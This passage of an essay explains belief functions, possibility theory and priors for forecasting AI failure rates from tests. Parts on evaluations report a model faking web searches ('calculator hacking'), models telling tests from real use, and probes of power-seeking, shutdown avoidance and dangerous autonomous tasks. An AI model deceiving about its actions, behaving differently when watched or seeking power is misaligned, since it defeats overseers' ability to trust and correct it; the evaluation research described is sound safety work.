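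- The belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. Belief measures the weight of evidence for a claim.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces are known not to have one. Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against a claim.

The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen faces. Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will occur, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I.

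The theory is most useful when the evidence concerns a source rather than the event. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The jury then has a belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but not a belief of 0.2 in his innocence, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence either way.

Suppose a technician who is 70% reliable tells the engineers that the fault will come before hour 20. By the same reasoning, they can place a weight of 0.7 on the range from hour 1 to hour 20 and leave the remaining 0.3 on the whole range from 1 to 100. The belief in an event is the total weight on ranges that lie entirely inside it, and its plausibility is the total weight on ranges that overlap it.

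| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fault before hour 20 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fault before hour 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fault after hour 20 | 0 | 0.3 |

To get a single distribution, a forecaster would have to spread the 0.7 over the first 20 hours, which requires choosing between hours and rates. The engineers assign the 0.7 to the whole range without dividing it. In terms of rates, the technician's report covers everything above 0.05 per hour, and every belief and plausibility stays the same.

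Without the technician, all the weight would lie on the full range. Every certain event would then have belief 1, every impossible event would have plausibility 0, and every merely possible event would have belief 0 and plausibility 1. The three-valued forecast is therefore a special case of a belief function.

### Combining two experts

When several people provide evidence, the analyst needs a rule for combining it. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. He chose the numbers to make the arithmetic simple. If both experts count everything else as evidence against a catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the entries gives

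- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 1 − 0.29 so that they add up to 1. Belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a combined triplet of [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

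The analyst could also interpret the experts' figures differently. The experts may have no evidence against a catastrophe and assign the remaining weight to ignorance, which would make the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Or they may count the remaining weight as evidence against a catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and so moves 70% of their weight to ignorance.

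| Reading of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

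Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles but drawn different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a kind of average of their assessments instead of adding one to the other.

The spread in the table comes mostly from how the analyst interprets the remaining 85% and 80%, which the experts' original percentages do not determine. This is a good argument for Lohn's main recommendation to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. He applies the same point to disagreements over the risk of human extinction from AI.

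Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results. Suppose one engineer gives 0.99 to a fault before hour 10 and 0.01 to a fault between hours 10 and 20, while another gives 0.99 to a fault after hour 20 and 0.01 to a fault between hours 10 and 20. They agree only on the middle period, where the product of their weights is 0.0001. Dempster's rule scales this up to 1, which makes a fault in that period certain even though both engineers considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the belief at 0.0001 and raises the plausibility to 1, which seems more sensible when two people contradict each other.

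Relabelling the outcomes does not affect either rule, because both use only the overlaps between ranges. But the list of outcomes can matter if the experts apply indifference before their views are combined. Suppose someone divides "no catastrophe" into "ordinary progress" and "great prosperity", and both experts split their weight on it evenly between the two. Their weights on each of these outcomes then multiply to only 0.17, and Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a weight of 0.03/0.37, or about 0.08. This is nearly twice the earlier figure, although neither expert has changed their mind about catastrophe. If they had left the weight on "no catastrophe" undivided, the result would have stayed at 0.042.

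### Possibility functions

A possibility function gives each value of a parameter a grade from 0 to 1, and at least one value must have grade 1 or come arbitrarily close to it. An event takes the highest grade among its values:

Π(A) = the highest f(θ) for θ in A.

A grade of 1 means that nothing in the available information counts against a value, so an event and its negation can both have grade 1. Forecasters express confidence with a second measure, necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility that the event does not occur. Suppose the engineers give grade 0.3 to hours before 20 and grade 1 to the rest. A fault before hour 10 then has possibility 0.3 and necessity 0, while a fault at hour 20 or later has possibility 1 and necessity 0.7. An event's possibility and necessity are also its plausibility and belief, respectively, because possibility functions correspond to belief functions whose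 weighted ranges are nested.

Changing the parameter is simpler for a possibility function than for a density. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conversion needs no derivative because a possibility function is not a density. Each new value takes the highest grade among the old values that correspond to it. For example, if 10 hours has grade 0.3, so does a rate of 0.1 per hour.

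A possibility function represents complete ignorance by giving every value of the parameter grade 1. The grades all stay at 1 when the parameter is re-expressed as a rate, a logarithm or anything else, because they do not have to add up to a fixed total. Possibility functions therefore represent ignorance the same way however the parameter is described, as the uniform prior was supposed to do.

### Possibility in hazard forecasts

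In *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, the atmospheric scientist John Lawson (2024) argues that possibility functions could improve warnings of rare hazards. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a rare event from a short record. Lawson argues that it is easier to say whether such an event is possible than how probable it is, so forecasters could issue useful warnings earlier. These warnings would most benefit people who would suffer badly if the event occurred and want to know how bad the risk could be.

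Lawson's example is winter ozone in Utah's Uinta Basin, where snow and calm air can trap pollution from the oil and gas industry. His system uses rules such as "if the wind is calm and the snow is deep, ozone is elevated". A wind of 1.6 metres per second counts as calm to degree 0.77, and 9.3 centimetres of snow counts as deep to degree 0.38. The rule takes the lower degree, so elevated ozone has a grade of 0.38, which Lawson translates as "somewhat possible".

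Sometimes no outcome reaches grade 1. The forecaster could divide all the grades by the highest one, but Lawson warns that this implies the system has covered every possible outcome. He suggests adding an "unsure" category whose grade is 1 minus the highest grade, so if the highest grade is 0.6, "unsure" receives 0.4. In *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, Lawson (2026) has since proposed a scorecard for judging forecasts of this kind.

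The case for earlier warnings is plausible, but the 2024 paper demonstrates a method without testing whether it helps anyone. A forecaster can call every hazard fully possible at any lead time, but that would be useless as a warning. To extend the useful range of forecasts, the system must also correctly give some hazards low grades.

### Turning ignorance into one probability

Someone comparing these forecasts with ordinary ones may want a single number. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that AI systems should represent their ignorance with tools such as sets of probabilities. They describe comparing such systems with others by reducing each set to its centre, a single "pignistic" probability (from the Latin for a wager). For a belief function, this means dividing any weight on a group of outcomes equally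 among those outcomes.

Equal division is the principle of indifference again. For the die, the unseen faces leave a weight of 3/6 on "star or blank". Half of this goes to the star, which gives

1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12.

But a person who thinks the unseen faces might have a star, a circle or nothing would give the star only a third of the weight, reducing its probability to 1/3. The belief and plausibility of a star are 1/6 and 4/6 on both lists. Engineers who divide the weight on the whole range of T evenly must likewise choose whether to divide it in hours, logarithms or rates, and the three choices give the same three answers as before.

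Lohn converts triplets to probabilities by a different formula, which ignores the unknown part:

p = C/(C + N).

For the die this is 1/3, the share of stars among the faces already seen. That is reasonable if the unseen faces are likely to resemble the seen ones, but this resemblance is an extra assumption about the die. The formula fails when all the evidence is on one side. For an expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], it gives a probability of 1, so weak evidence for a catastrophe becomes certainty if nobody has found evidence against it. Under full ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, the indefinite form Boole proposed for this case.

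Lohn adds in a footnote that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. If this means splitting the ignorance equally between the two sides, the probability is C + I/2. The expert's figure would then be 0.575 instead of 1, and full ignorance would give 0.5. The 0.5 depends on treating catastrophe and no catastrophe as two equal cases, so a longer list of outcomes would change it.

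### Where the grades come from

A forecaster can avoid these problems by reporting belief and plausibility, or possibility and necessity, without converting them. But unless the forecast is vacuous, someone has to supply the numbers, and the choice of parameter can still influence them.

Suppose the engineers think that late faults are more plausible than early ones. They give hour 100 a possibility of 1 and hour 1 a possibility of 0, and draw a straight line between them. If they draw the line against hours, a fault before hour 10 has a possibility of 9/99, or about 0.09. The possibility is 0.5 if they draw it against the logarithm of T, and about 0.91 if they draw it against the rate. The uniform priors gave the same three numbers. Each possibility function converts correctly from one parameter to another, but the function that the engineers get from a straight line depends on which parameter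 they use to draw it.

The same applies to Lawson's grades for wind and snow, which come from curves that people drew using expert knowledge and past observations. He builds the curves from straight segments, and a segment that is straight in wind speed would not be straight in wind energy. This matters less when forecasters have enough observations to correct a badly drawn curve.

An analyst can calculate grades from data instead of drawing a curve. The relative likelihood of a parameter value is the probability (or density) it gives to the data, divided by the highest probability (or density) that any admissible value gives to them. If a similar machine with the same average waiting time failed at hour 20, the exponential model gives grade 1 to an average of 20 hours, about 0.74 to 10 hours and 0.45 to 100 hours. An engineer who works with failure rates instead of average waiting times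 gets the same grades, because each grade compares how well two parameter values fit the same observation.

Ni and colleagues apply this approach to neural networks that classify images. They grade each setting of a network's parameters by how well it fits the training data, and give each prediction the highest grade of any setting that produces it. In their tests, an approximation to this method matched or beat most rival methods at recognising unfamiliar images. These networks had many thousands of training examples, but forecasters of a new hazard do not have that many.

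The strength of the grades is also open to choice when no probability model links the parameter to the data. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) note in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* that raising every grade to the same positive power produces another valid possibility function. Squaring the grades turns 0.5 into 0.25 and leaves 1 unchanged, which preserves the order of the values but expresses more confidence in the differences between them. The paper concludes that "one cannot learn how well one knows something", having shown that the evidence alone cannot determine the right power.

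Belief functions have the same difficulty with the reliability of a source. The 30% in Lohn's example was the analyst's judgement, and an analyst who chose 60% would have got different results from the same experts. Lohn accepts that asking for belief and plausibility still means putting numbers on something nobody can measure. He hopes it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether a catastrophe will occur. That seems likely for a witness with a history of testimony, but it is less clear for experts on an event that has never happened, since nobody can check their earlier predictions of it.

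## Learning a failure rate from test runs

Developers can test a new AI system before releasing it, so they rarely have to forecast from ignorance alone. Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure and will face 1,000,000 similar runs after release. Every run has the same unknown chance of failure, θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The clean record is evidence against high failure rates and should bring the beliefs of people with different priors closer together.

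### A thousand clean runs

A system with failure rate θ gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^n. Under a uniform prior, the density for θ after n clean runs is therefore proportional to (1 − θ)^n, and scaling it to a total of 1 gives (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n. The probability of m further clean runs is the average of (1 − θ)^m under this density:

P(no failure in m runs) = ∫ (1 − θ)^m (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

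After 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives a probability of 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.001, that the next 1,000,000 runs will all be clean. Jeffreys's prior for a fixed number of runs is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), as it was for the coin tossed ten times. With this prior, the same steps give approximately √(n/(n + m)), or about 0.032.

| Further runs | P(no failure), uniform prior | P(no failure), Jeffreys's prior |
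|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

The chance that the next run fails is 1/1,002 under the uniform prior and 1/2,002 under Jeffreys's. Both are below 0.001, so a developer who cares only about the next run can usually ignore the difference. But the probability of no failure in the next million runs is about thirty times higher under Jeffreys's prior.

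A thousand clean tests barely distinguish between the failure rates that matter over a million runs. A system will probably get through a million runs without failing only if its failure rate is about one in a million or lower. The probability of 1,000 clean tests is 0.999 at that rate and 0.990 at a rate ten times higher, so the relative weights of the two rates still come almost entirely from the prior. Before any tests, Jeffreys's prior gives rates below one in a million a probability of about 0.0006, while the uniform prior gives them 0.000001.

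Other priors widen the range of forecasts further. If the prior is uniform in θ^a, the probability of a million clean runs after 1,000 clean tests is about 0.001^a, which is one in a million for a = 2 and about one half for a = 0.1. The developer could bring the forecasts closer together by running about as many tests as there will be runs in deployment. After a million clean tests, the probability of a million more clean runs is 0.50 under the uniform prior and 0.71 under Jeffreys's prior.

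### What counts as one run

Suppose that each run lasts ten hours and that the system has the same chance of failing in every hour. A developer who puts a uniform prior on the failure rate per run assigns a probability of 1/2 to a failure in the first run. A colleague who puts a uniform prior on the rate per hour treats the run as ten trials. The formula gives a probability of 1/11 for ten hours without a failure, so the colleague's probability of a failure in the first run is 10/11. With a uniform prior on the rate per minute, the probability of a failure would be 600/601.

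A few tests remove most of this disagreement. After five clean runs, the developer who counts runs gives 1/7 (0.14) for a failure in the next one, and the colleague who counts 50 clean hours gives 10/61 (0.16). If the unit of time shrinks towards zero, the probability of no failure in the next t hours after T clean hours approaches

T/(T + t).

This no longer depends on the unit, but it works only after some failure-free time, because it makes immediate failure certain when T = 0. The research organisation Epoch published a time-invariant form of Laplace's rule in 2022 to deal with the same problem.

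Counting runs and counting hours also give similar long forecasts. After 1,000 clean ten-hour runs, both methods give a probability of about 0.001 that a million more runs will all be clean. A prior that is uniform over the failure rate per hour puts more weight on high failure rates per run, but in practice the tests soon rule those out. Near zero, it is almost flat, like the prior that is uniform over the failure rate per run. Jeffreys's prior, by contrast, rises steeply near zero, where all the rates fit a clean record about equally well. More tests therefore settle disputes about high failure rates much sooner than disputes about the shape of the prior near zero.

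Dividing a task into steps has a larger effect than dividing it into hours. In 2024, researchers led by Mary Phuong tested whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete dangerous tasks on their own, such as acquiring resources. Complete successes are rare, so they divided each task into milestones, started the model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and gave each milestone's success rate an independent uniform prior. For a task with four milestones, these priors give the model a 1/16 probability of completing the whole task on its first attempt, before any tests. A uniform prior on the whole task's success rate would give 1/2. If the model fails all ten attempts at every milestone, the probability of success falls to 1/12 for each milestone and about 1 in 21,000 for the whole task. With a uniform prior on the whole task's success rate, ten failed attempts at the task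 would give 1/12.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one of these records without a prior. The models had failed all forty attempts at a four-milestone task. They calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because it then no longer needs four successes in a row.

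### Forecasts that barely learn

A forecaster who reports only what is certain, possible or impossible learns very little from clean runs. The first clean run excludes a failure rate of exactly 1, which would have made it impossible. At any lower rate, even 1,000 clean runs have some probability, although for a rate of 0.99 that probability is 10^−2000. Every rate from 0 up to but not including 1 therefore remains possible, however many clean runs there are. A failure in the next run is also still possible, as it was before the tests.

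Unlike a failure rate, the faulty machine's hidden parameter T fixed the exact hour of the fault. If the machine is still running at hour 10, the engineers can exclude every earlier value of T. Observations narrow a set-valued forecast quickly when they rule out some parameter values, but hardly at all when they only make those values less likely.

The set of all priors has the same problem, as Benétreau-Dupin noted. Some priors in the set allow only two failure rates, 0 and 1/2. Each clean run halves their odds on 1/2, so 1,000 clean runs divide those odds by 2^1000. But one of these priors starts with odds of 99 × 2^1000 to one on 1/2, and after the tests it still gives that rate a probability of 99%. The same construction works with any rate below 1 and any number of runs, so the bounds on the probability of failure in the next run remain 0 and 1.

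The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by limiting how stubborn the priors can be. For a system that either fails or does not, each prior in Walley's set has an average failure rate t and a strength s, which works like a number of imaginary earlier runs. After k failures in n runs, the probability that the next run fails is

(k + st)/(n + s).

The uniform prior has s = 2 and t = 1/2, while Jeffreys's has s = 1 and t = 1/2. Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With no runs, the range is 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean runs, it is 0 to about 0.001 for s = 1, or 0 to about 0.002 for s = 2.

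Another advantage of s = 1 is that the upper limit does not depend on the unit of trial. After five ten-hour runs without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure in the next run is 1/6 whether the forecaster counts runs or hours. With s = 2, it is 0.29 counting runs and 0.30 counting hours. The model is much less informative about the next million runs. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability of no failure in those runs ranges from about 0.001 to 1 for s = 1, and from about one in a million to 1 for s = 2. These ranges seem a fair report of what the tests show, but they will disappoint a developer who wants a single probability.

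A possibility function can represent complete ignorance about a failure rate and still be updated with test results. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) gives the possibilistic version of Bayes's rule, which multiplies each parameter value's grade by the probability of the data given that value, then divides by the highest product. If every failure rate starts with grade 1, then after 1,000 runs without a failure the rate θ has grade (1 − θ)^1000. This is about 0.37 for a rate of 0.001, 0.05 for 0.003 and 0.00004 for 0.01.

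The set of all priors describes the same initial ignorance as the possibilistic approach, but the two are updated differently. Updating each prior separately keeps even the priors that the data change least, while the possibilistic rule lowers a failure rate's grade whenever another rate fits the data better.

### Bounds that need no prior

A confidence bound also uses the probability that each failure rate gives to the data. To find the 95% bound after 1,000 clean runs, the developer looks for the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

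(1 − θ)^1000 = 0.05, so θ ≈ 0.003.

If the failure rate were above 0.003 per run, a test of 1,000 runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. This bound is the same whether the developer counts runs or hours, because converting the hourly bound to ten-hour runs gives 0.003 again. But it does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.003, a claim that would require a prior. It also leaves the long-range forecast very uncertain, since a rate below 0.003 is compatible with anything from no failures to about 3,000 in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

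The guarantee depends on how the developer decides when to stop testing. Suppose the developer restarts the count after every failure and reports the first 1,000 clean runs in a row. A system that fails once in 200 runs would eventually pass this test, after about 30,000 runs on average. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.003 on a failure rate that is actually 0.005.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next run reveals a type of failure nobody has yet seen. The paper focuses on unseen types because it assumes that developers can repair or plan for the ones they know. The bound remains valid no matter when the tester stops. The classic estimate of this probability, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of types seen exactly once divided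 by the number of runs. If six types have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.006.

Li and colleagues point out that a bound fixed before testing would have to be 1, because a system could have so many rare types of failure that even a very long test would find only a small share of them. A bound that uses the results can be lower. Such a system would keep producing new types during the test, so a long stretch without new ones is evidence that few remain. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound, which is valid only for a fixed number of runs.

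The developer still has to decide which failures belong to the same type. Putting all accidental deletions in one category will yield fewer new types than separating deleted files from deleted databases. Li and colleagues allow several definitions, such as counting a failure as new if existing safeguards would not prevent it. That definition suits the purpose of the test well, but it makes the probability depend on both the safeguards and the system.

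The statistician Ryan Martin wants something between a confidence bound and a prior. It would grade every claim about the parameter, with a guarantee about how often the grades mislead. *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference* (Martin, 2025) starts from the relative likelihood, which for 1,000 clean runs is the function (1 − θ)^1000 above. But grades from the relative likelihood don't correspond to fixed error rates. If the true failure rate were 0.001, it would give that rate a grade of 0.37 or less in about 45% of 1,000-run tests.

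Martin's remedy is to replace each grade with the frequency of a grade at least as low:

π(θ) = P(a new test would give θ a relative likelihood no higher than the observed one | θ).

The rate 0.001 then has grade 0.45 instead of 0.37. In general, the true rate gets a grade of α or less in at most a fraction α of tests, so the rates with a grade of at least 0.05 form a 95% confidence set. After 1,000 clean runs, this set extends from 0 to about 0.0031. All rates up to about 0.00037 have grade 1, because the data contain no evidence against them.

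Martin argues against default priors because they can produce false confidence, meaning that they regularly give high probability to a false claim. Suppose a system's true failure rate is one in two million runs. Almost every test of 1,000 runs will have no failures, and after such a test the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.999 that the failure rate exceeds one in a million. Jeffreys's prior gives about 0.96. Both priors will therefore support this false claim in almost every test. In Martin's system, the claim and its negation both have possibility 1 after a test with no failures, so the test supports neither.

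The uniform prior would be right on average over many systems if their failure rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only one such system in a million would have a rate below one in a million, so a confident bet against a rate that low would nearly always win. But nobody has evidence that failure rates are spread this way. The example therefore seems a strong argument against treating a default prior as knowledge, but a weaker one against a prior based on the records of comparable systems.

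Possibilistic inference gives up a single probability to get its guarantee. Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, does not expect statisticians to abandon probability soon and derives from the grades a single distribution that keeps some of their reliability. The distribution cannot keep all of that reliability, because the false-confidence result applies to any method of this kind that returns one distribution.

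### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers can sometimes learn more from a test by measuring how close each run came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's responses to the same query vary, so they define the query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually look safe in a test, but is more dangerous than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion.

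Deployment risk often comes mostly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these will be, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of how rare each score is. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. This is equivalent to assuming that −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

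Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. If it instead falls by 2 each time, the forecasts are 0.01 and 1. The choice of scale matters here, as it did for priors, but results from extreme value statistics give some reason to prefer the scale that Jones and colleagues use, and larger samples can test it.

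The researchers tested the method on four Claude models from Anthropic with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50. In most of these experiments the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but doesn't count other answers with the same content. They also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

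Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful answer instead of one specific answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original model does gets a weight of one thousandth. With this method, they estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

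They also found that tests with one answer per query can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per query, 74% of the queries had produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent changes of wording also affected the results. For one query, rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 0.19. A failure rate for a request therefore means little without a description of how people will phrase the request.

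*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weighting method can also fail. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, the weights for that kind can become extremely large and make the estimate unreliable. The paper considers agents that might have a billion users, for which even a failure rate of one in a billion can lead to many failures.

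Rare inputs cause a similar problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a dangerous kind of prompt that would probably not appear in an evaluation of a million prompts but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion deployment prompts. A forecast based on the worst scores in the evaluation will then tend to be too optimistic. The paper proposes training agents so that the worst scores in a small sample of inputs predict the worst scores in a large one. This could make forecasts more accurate for kinds of input included in the training, but it is hard to see how it would help with other kinds.

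### When deployment differs from the tests

All of these calculations assume that the runs after release resemble the tests. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that their test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates how much an average rate leaves out when conditions change. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%, but whose failures depend in different ways on how winding the road is and how thick the fog. A developer who knows only the average cannot tell which system to use on a foggy motorway.

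OpenAI has measured the difference between tests and real use for its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and generated the next reply with the model awaiting release. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations to check the forecasts they had made from the generated replies.

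Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons from three releases. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior differ only by a factor of two in their forecasts for the next run after a clean test. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys estimate, (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N conversations, to avoid rates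 of zero when they compare forecasts. The choice of prior hardly matters for a behaviour this common, but the test setting made a very large difference.

The researchers traced most of the error to the simulated environment, which did not reproduce how the released product generated its replies. The discrepancy remained when they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Without this discrepancy, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the sampling system, so this error may not recur, but they could measure it only because they already had deployment data.

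A system's failure rate in ordinary safety tests may also be a poor guide to its rate in use if the system behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of conversations as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figures for simulated deployments were much closer to those for real conversations.

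Milestone tests face the same difficulty. They assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a transport assumption. It could fail if the agent improves between attempts or finds another route to the goal, and the test results cannot confirm that it holds.

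A developer who doubts that the tests cover every situation can still calculate a limit. Suppose that 95% of runs after release resemble the 1,000 clean tests and 5% are of a kind that nobody has tested. The tests limit the failure rate for the familiar runs to 0.003 at 95% confidence, while the rate for the others could be anything up to 1. The overall rate could then be as high as

(0.95 × 0.003) + (0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.053.

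More clean tests of the familiar kind would reduce the first term but leave the limit above 0.05. To lower the limit further, the developer would have to test the new kind of run, or find a good reason to think it is no more likely to fail than the familiar kind.

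## Scoring and acting on forecasts without a single probability

If a forecast gives only a failure rate of "at most 0.053" or the label "possible", a developer has to decide without an expected loss. It is also hard to judge afterwards whether the forecaster who supplied the range did well.

### Rewarding sharpness as well as truth

A forecaster who calls every outcome possible will always pass a test that checks only for errors. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines such a test for forecasts that give each event a lower and an upper probability. The forecasts pass if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For example, if an engineer gives each of ten machines a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 of an early fault, the forecasts pass when two, three or four machines have one. If the engineer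 instead gives every machine a probability of 0 to 1, the forecasts pass however many have a fault.

A useful score must therefore penalise vagueness too. The interval score, which Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, takes as an example, does this for a forecast that a quantity will lie between l and u:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the quantity misses the interval).

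Lower scores are better, and a smaller α increases the penalty for a miss. Suppose α is 0.2 and an engineer forecasts a fault between hours 5 and 25. The score is 20 if the fault comes in that period, and 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if it comes at hour 30. The forecast "between hours 1 and 100" always scores 99.

The Delphi group, which ran the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, averaged interval scores at several values of α. By November 2021 it was building its combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

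Interval scores work well when everyone agrees on the scale, as they do for counts of hospital patients. For the faulty machine, the score again depends on whether forecasts are stated as times or rates. Suppose one engineer forecasts a fault between hours 1 and 10, another says between hours 10 and 100, and the fault comes at hour 10. Both are right, and their intervals are 9 and 90 hours wide, so the first engineer's score is ten times better. If the same forecasts are stated in faults per hour, the widths are 0.9 and 0.09, so the second engineer's score is ten times better. Forecasters can say which outcomes are possible without a measure of size, but rewarding them for naming a smaller set requires one.

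When the outcomes form a list, the score can count them. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, study programs that classify an item by returning a set of possible classes. A set of k classes earns

(θ(k − 1) + 1)/k²

if it contains the right class, and nothing otherwise. A correct single class always earns 1. A correct pair earns 0.5 when θ = 1, 0.75 when θ = 2 and 1 when θ = 3, so a higher θ is kinder to caution.

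Lopes de Souza and colleagues argue that the right θ depends on the user, and propose finding it by asking people to compare results. For example, one program always names a single class and is right 80% of the time. Another names the right class alone in 65% of cases and a pair containing it in a further 20%. The two programs' average scores are equal at θ = 2, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the second program therefore has a θ above 2, and further comparisons narrow the range. This is a sensible way to decide how much credit a vague forecast should get, although k still depends on how finely someone has divided the classes.

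### A scorecard for possibility forecasts

Lawson reports five numbers instead of one. His example uses the US Storm Prediction Center's risk categories, which run from none through marginal, slight, enhanced and moderate to high. The forecaster gives each category a possibility grade. Most of the five numbers use rescaled grades, meaning each grade divided by the highest one.

- Depth-of-truth is the rescaled grade of the category that occurs.
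- Diffuseness is the average of all the rescaled grades.
- Support margin is depth-of-truth minus diffuseness.
- Ignorance is 1 minus the highest original grade.
- Conditional necessity is 1 minus the highest rescaled grade among the categories that do not occur.

He also converts the grades to probabilities. The ignorance becomes the probability of his "unsure" category, and the other categories share the rest in proportion to their grades. To calculate the information gain in bits, he divides the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred by its historical frequency, then takes the base-2 logarithm. A gain of one bit means that the forecast probability was twice the historical frequency.

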